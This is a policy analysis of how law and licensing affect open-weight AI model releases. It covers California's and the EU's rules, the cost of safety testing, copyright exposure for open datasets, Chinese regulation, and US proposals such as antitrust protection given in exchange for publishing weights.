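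California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, suits open weights less well. It covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. If such a company licenses its system to somebody who disables the hidden marking that the Act requires, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. A publisher that used Apache 2.0 can't do this, because that licence is irrevocable. A 2025 amendment is more promising, because the sites that offer these systems for download can obey it. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the marking. Users can still remove the marking after downloading a system.

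### What testing costs a small team

Every publisher controls whether its model is tested and documented before release, but a small one may not be able to afford the work. A test costs roughly the same whether the model was cheap or expensive to train. Suppose a short safety report costs $20,000 in staff time and a serious worst-case test costs $500,000. Both figures are invented, since publishers rarely reveal their compliance costs. The training costs use the same chip prices as before.

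| Training compute in FLOP | Cost of training | Report as a share of training cost | Worst-case test as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $330,000 | 6% | 152% |
| 10^24 | $3.3 million | 0.6% | 15% |
| 10^25 | $33 million | 0.06% | 1.5% |

Every publisher in the table can afford the report. The worst-case test would more than double the cost of the smallest model, which is also the least likely to be dangerous. A law that required the test for all general-purpose models would therefore drive out small publishers and make almost nobody safer. Even a university in the last row may struggle to pay for the test, because its computing time may have come as a grant that it can't spend on security experts.

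Public institutions can produce fully open models, as Apertus shows. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, published it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $21 million at the prices in the table. This amount of compute is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the publishers need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but not the tests that Article 55 requires.

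The Apertus team addressed copyright in how it built the model. It excluded pages whose owners had used a file to tell AI crawlers to stay away, even if other people had collected those pages before the owners objected. It also filtered out personal data. During training, it left a small share of tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, which makes the model less likely to memorise long passages word for word.

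A successor that used 60% more computing would cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the universities would then have the same Article 55 duties as a large company unless they could rebut the presumption. Regulators could soften this big increase in duties for a modest increase in computing by accepting tests from a shared public laboratory, or by letting a publisher rebut the presumption easily when much stronger open models already exist.

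### Copyright claims against fully open projects

Fully open projects have another problem, because publishing training data makes it easier for copyright owners to sue. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer that reveals its data takes a greater legal risk than one that used the same material but hides it. They cite lawsuits against Stability AI, which had trained image models on the public LAION datasets.

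In 2020 EleutherAI published the Pile, a large text dataset for training models. It included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, and anyone could look up which books it contained. A Danish group representing rights holders had Books3 taken offline in 2023, and authors cited the collection in lawsuits against companies that had trained on it. A company that had copied the same books privately would have been much harder to catch.

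EleutherAI and its partners responded in June 2025 by publishing the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text. Assembling it took a lot of work because people had to check licences by hand. Two models with 7 billion weights trained on this data performed about as well as older models of the same size trained with a similar amount of computing, such as Llama 2. So a careful team can train a decent small model without taking this legal risk. It is less clear whether the approach works for a model as large as Inkling, because the supply of openly licensed text is limited.

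EleutherAI also said at the time that lawsuits had made companies more secretive but had not much changed what they trained on, and that researchers at some companies had said they could not publish work on data because of lawsuits. EleutherAI campaigns for openness, so it has an interest in this claim, but it was reporting what researchers had told it, not predicting the effects of a future law.

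Secrecy doesn't fully protect a company from lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic, which publishes neither its weights nor its training data, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. But the writers who sued had to go to court for evidence a fully open project would have published on its website.

Few developers now take this risk. One that does is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its OLMo models with their data. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* quotes the computer scientist James Landay as saying that open weights let people run a model, while full openness also lets them decide whether to trust it and build on it. He thinks nearly all American and Chinese laboratories stop at open weights.

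Bommasani and colleagues suggest that mandatory disclosure could help in some cases, because a secretive developer would lose part of its advantage. The EU and California already require summaries of training data, but a vague summary reveals far less than a published dataset. A legislature could also protect noncommercial dataset publishers that promptly remove copyrighted works on request, much as American law protects websites that host other people's uploads. Copyright owners could still sue companies that trained on the works. Without such protection, a rule meant to encourage openness may mainly lead developers to release weights without disclosing their training data.

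### Changes in what companies release

Nobody appears to have measured how many releases regulation has prevented. This would be hard to measure, because a company that abandons a release rarely announces it. Companies restricted or delayed a release in several known cases, but only some of these have much to do with law.

| Model | What the company did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models, 2024 | Gave no licence to people or companies based in the EU | European regulation, probably privacy law |
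| Several of Tencent's Hunyuan models | Excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the licence | Probably regulation |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Postponed the release | Its own safety testing |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3, 2026 | Published the weights two weeks after the announcement | The model's unexpected skill at finding security flaws |
| Amazon's Ergo, 2026 | Restricted large companies from selling access | Probably commercial |

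Meta's case is the clearest evidence that regulation changed a release. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulatory environment, but it kept offering its text models in the EU and was then in a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator over training on Europeans' social media posts. The case is therefore better evidence about privacy law than about the AI Act. European developers still lost access to the weights, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them.

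Companies have continued to publish large models since the Commission gained its power to fine them in August 2026. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon (2026) published Ergo, a model for coding and agents, on 1 December. Its comparison table also includes open-weight models from Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

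These releases cast doubt on the strongest predictions, at least for large companies. The EU's duties on systemic-risk models did not stop a European company from publishing a trillion-parameter model. But the releases don't prove that the rules had no effect. Mistral might have published sooner without them, and a university that dropped its plans would not appear in Amazon's table.

#### Ergo's licence

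A count of downloadable models can overstate how many are open source. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, describes the licence for Amazon's Ergo model as generous but not open source. Companies can use the model internally or build it into a product for free. But according to AI Founders' *Amazon's Ergo Is Free to Download* (2026), a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs an agreement with Amazon before it can sell access to Ergo through an API. This restriction protects Amazon's own sales of API access.

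The licence probably disqualifies Ergo from the EU's open-source exemption, since a revenue limit works much like the user limits that the Commission rejects. This may not matter to Amazon, because the exemption doesn't cover models above the systemic-risk threshold. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token, so it would have passed that threshold if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens.

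Amazon's restriction also gives the company some control after release, because it could refuse to sign an agreement with a large host that doesn't monitor for serious misuse. If developers are responsible for what they control, a publisher that keeps the right to choose its large hosts should use that right for safety as well as profit. The downside is less competition between hosts and probably higher prices.

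Custom licence terms are becoming more common. Cooley advises companies to check open-weight licences for limits on commercial use and volume, and for bans on using a model's output to train a competitor. Most of these terms protect the publisher's business, so not every restrictive licence is an effect of regulation.

### Publishers in other countries

Many of the strongest open models come from companies that American and European regulators can't easily reach. In Amazon's own comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public benchmarks, and Ergo leads on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's internal tests. Cornelißen notes that Amazon did not include DeepSeek, another major Chinese publisher.

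The AI Act applies to a Chinese publisher as soon as it offers its weights in the EU, but enforcement depends largely on whether the company has something to lose there. A company that sells API access to European customers risks fines and lost revenue. One that only uploads its weights to an American website might ignore the European Commission, which would then have to ask hosts to remove the model. American states would have similar trouble enforcing a duty to publish test results against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

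In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet. If it adopts some, officials can test the published weights of Chinese models without the publishers' help. A test would be most useful before publication, but officials can't run one then unless the publisher cooperates.

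#### China's own rules

China regulates its AI companies mainly when they offer services to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Services must also keep forbidden content, including political content, out of their answers. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated material.

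These rules require much more of Moonshot AI or Z.AI as the operator of a chatbot than as a publisher of weights. None of them requires the company to find out what someone abroad could do with the model after removing its refusals, and no Chinese rule requires tests of how much the model helps with making a biological weapon. The content rules may still affect foreign users, because a company might train a model to avoid certain subjects in Chinese politics and then publish the same weights.

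#### Duties on those who bring a model in

Duties on hosts and product builders work better across borders, because an American bank that builds an assistant on Kimi is subject to American law. Cooley already advises such companies to check who developed a model, where it was trained, and whether trade restrictions apply to it.

A legislature could extend a testing requirement to large hosts by treating them somewhat like importers. EU product liability law already lets an injured person sue whoever imported a defective product from outside the EU. Under the extended requirement, if the foreign publisher of a highly capable model provided no credible worst-case test, a large domestic host would have to obtain one before selling access. Several hosts could share the cost of a single test. People could still download the weights from a foreign site, so the rule would do little to stop a determined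 criminal. But it would give foreign publishers a commercial reason to test their models, and domestic publishers would no longer be the only ones paying for tests.

Some measures against Chinese models could also harm publishers elsewhere. According to Axios, advocates warn that treating distillation as intellectual property theft could lead to restrictions on open-weight models in general, including those that companies developed independently.

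### Proposals to encourage publication

Several proposals would encourage American companies to publish more open-weight models. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from, unless trade barriers prevent it. If so, publicising the risks of Chinese models will achieve little without a good alternative.

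#### Antitrust protection in return for weights

The most detailed proposal is *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer wrote for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in October 2026. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the distillation of their models. The proposal would grant this protection only to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

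The three argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and hard to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete to run American models, pushing prices down towards the cost of computing. Ergo's licence would weaken this effect, so Congress would have to decide which restrictions a qualifying licence could include.

The proposal fits the control principle fairly well, because the main safety check comes before publication and a laboratory isn't responsible for every later copy. A schedule would also give software companies and other defenders time to prepare. But it could put pressure on evaluators to approve a model by the promised date, so the law should let a laboratory miss a date without penalty when a model fails. Laboratories might also technically comply with the agreement by publishing weak models. The biggest drawback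 may be the antitrust protection, since it would help a few leading companies cooperate, perhaps at the expense of smaller publishers. Congress could limit the protection to sharing information about specific threats and exclude agreements on prices or customers.

#### The Business Software Alliance

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models. The BSA said that companies across industries benefit from these models, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

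BSA had set out a fuller programme in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). It asked governments to publish guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. It also wanted federal agencies to judge AI products on performance and security, without excluding those built on open models. That month, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Such a clause would not regulate developers who publish open weights, but it could still discourage them from publishing, because companies that sell to the government would have less reason to build on open weights.

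BSA's members want a wide choice of cheap models, and Nvidia, which hosts a July industry letter defending open weights, wants to sell the chips that run such models. Their forecasts of higher costs and weaker competition are plausible, but they come from companies that expect to benefit from open weights.

The group's main principle is "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release". This would place duties on organisations that deploy AI, including many of its own members, which makes it more credible than a request to regulate somebody else. A bank should answer for how it uses a model, whether or not the weights are public. But publishing weights is also conduct, and no later user can make up for a publisher that skipped its tests. In a July letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) seems to accept part of this. It called for a "role-based" approach and narrow safeguards on frontier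 models that pose national security risks, and recommended machine-readable standards for marking where content came from. If Congress adopts such standards, it should require publishers to supply the marking tools and apply them on their own services, and make hosts and product builders responsible for keeping them switched on.
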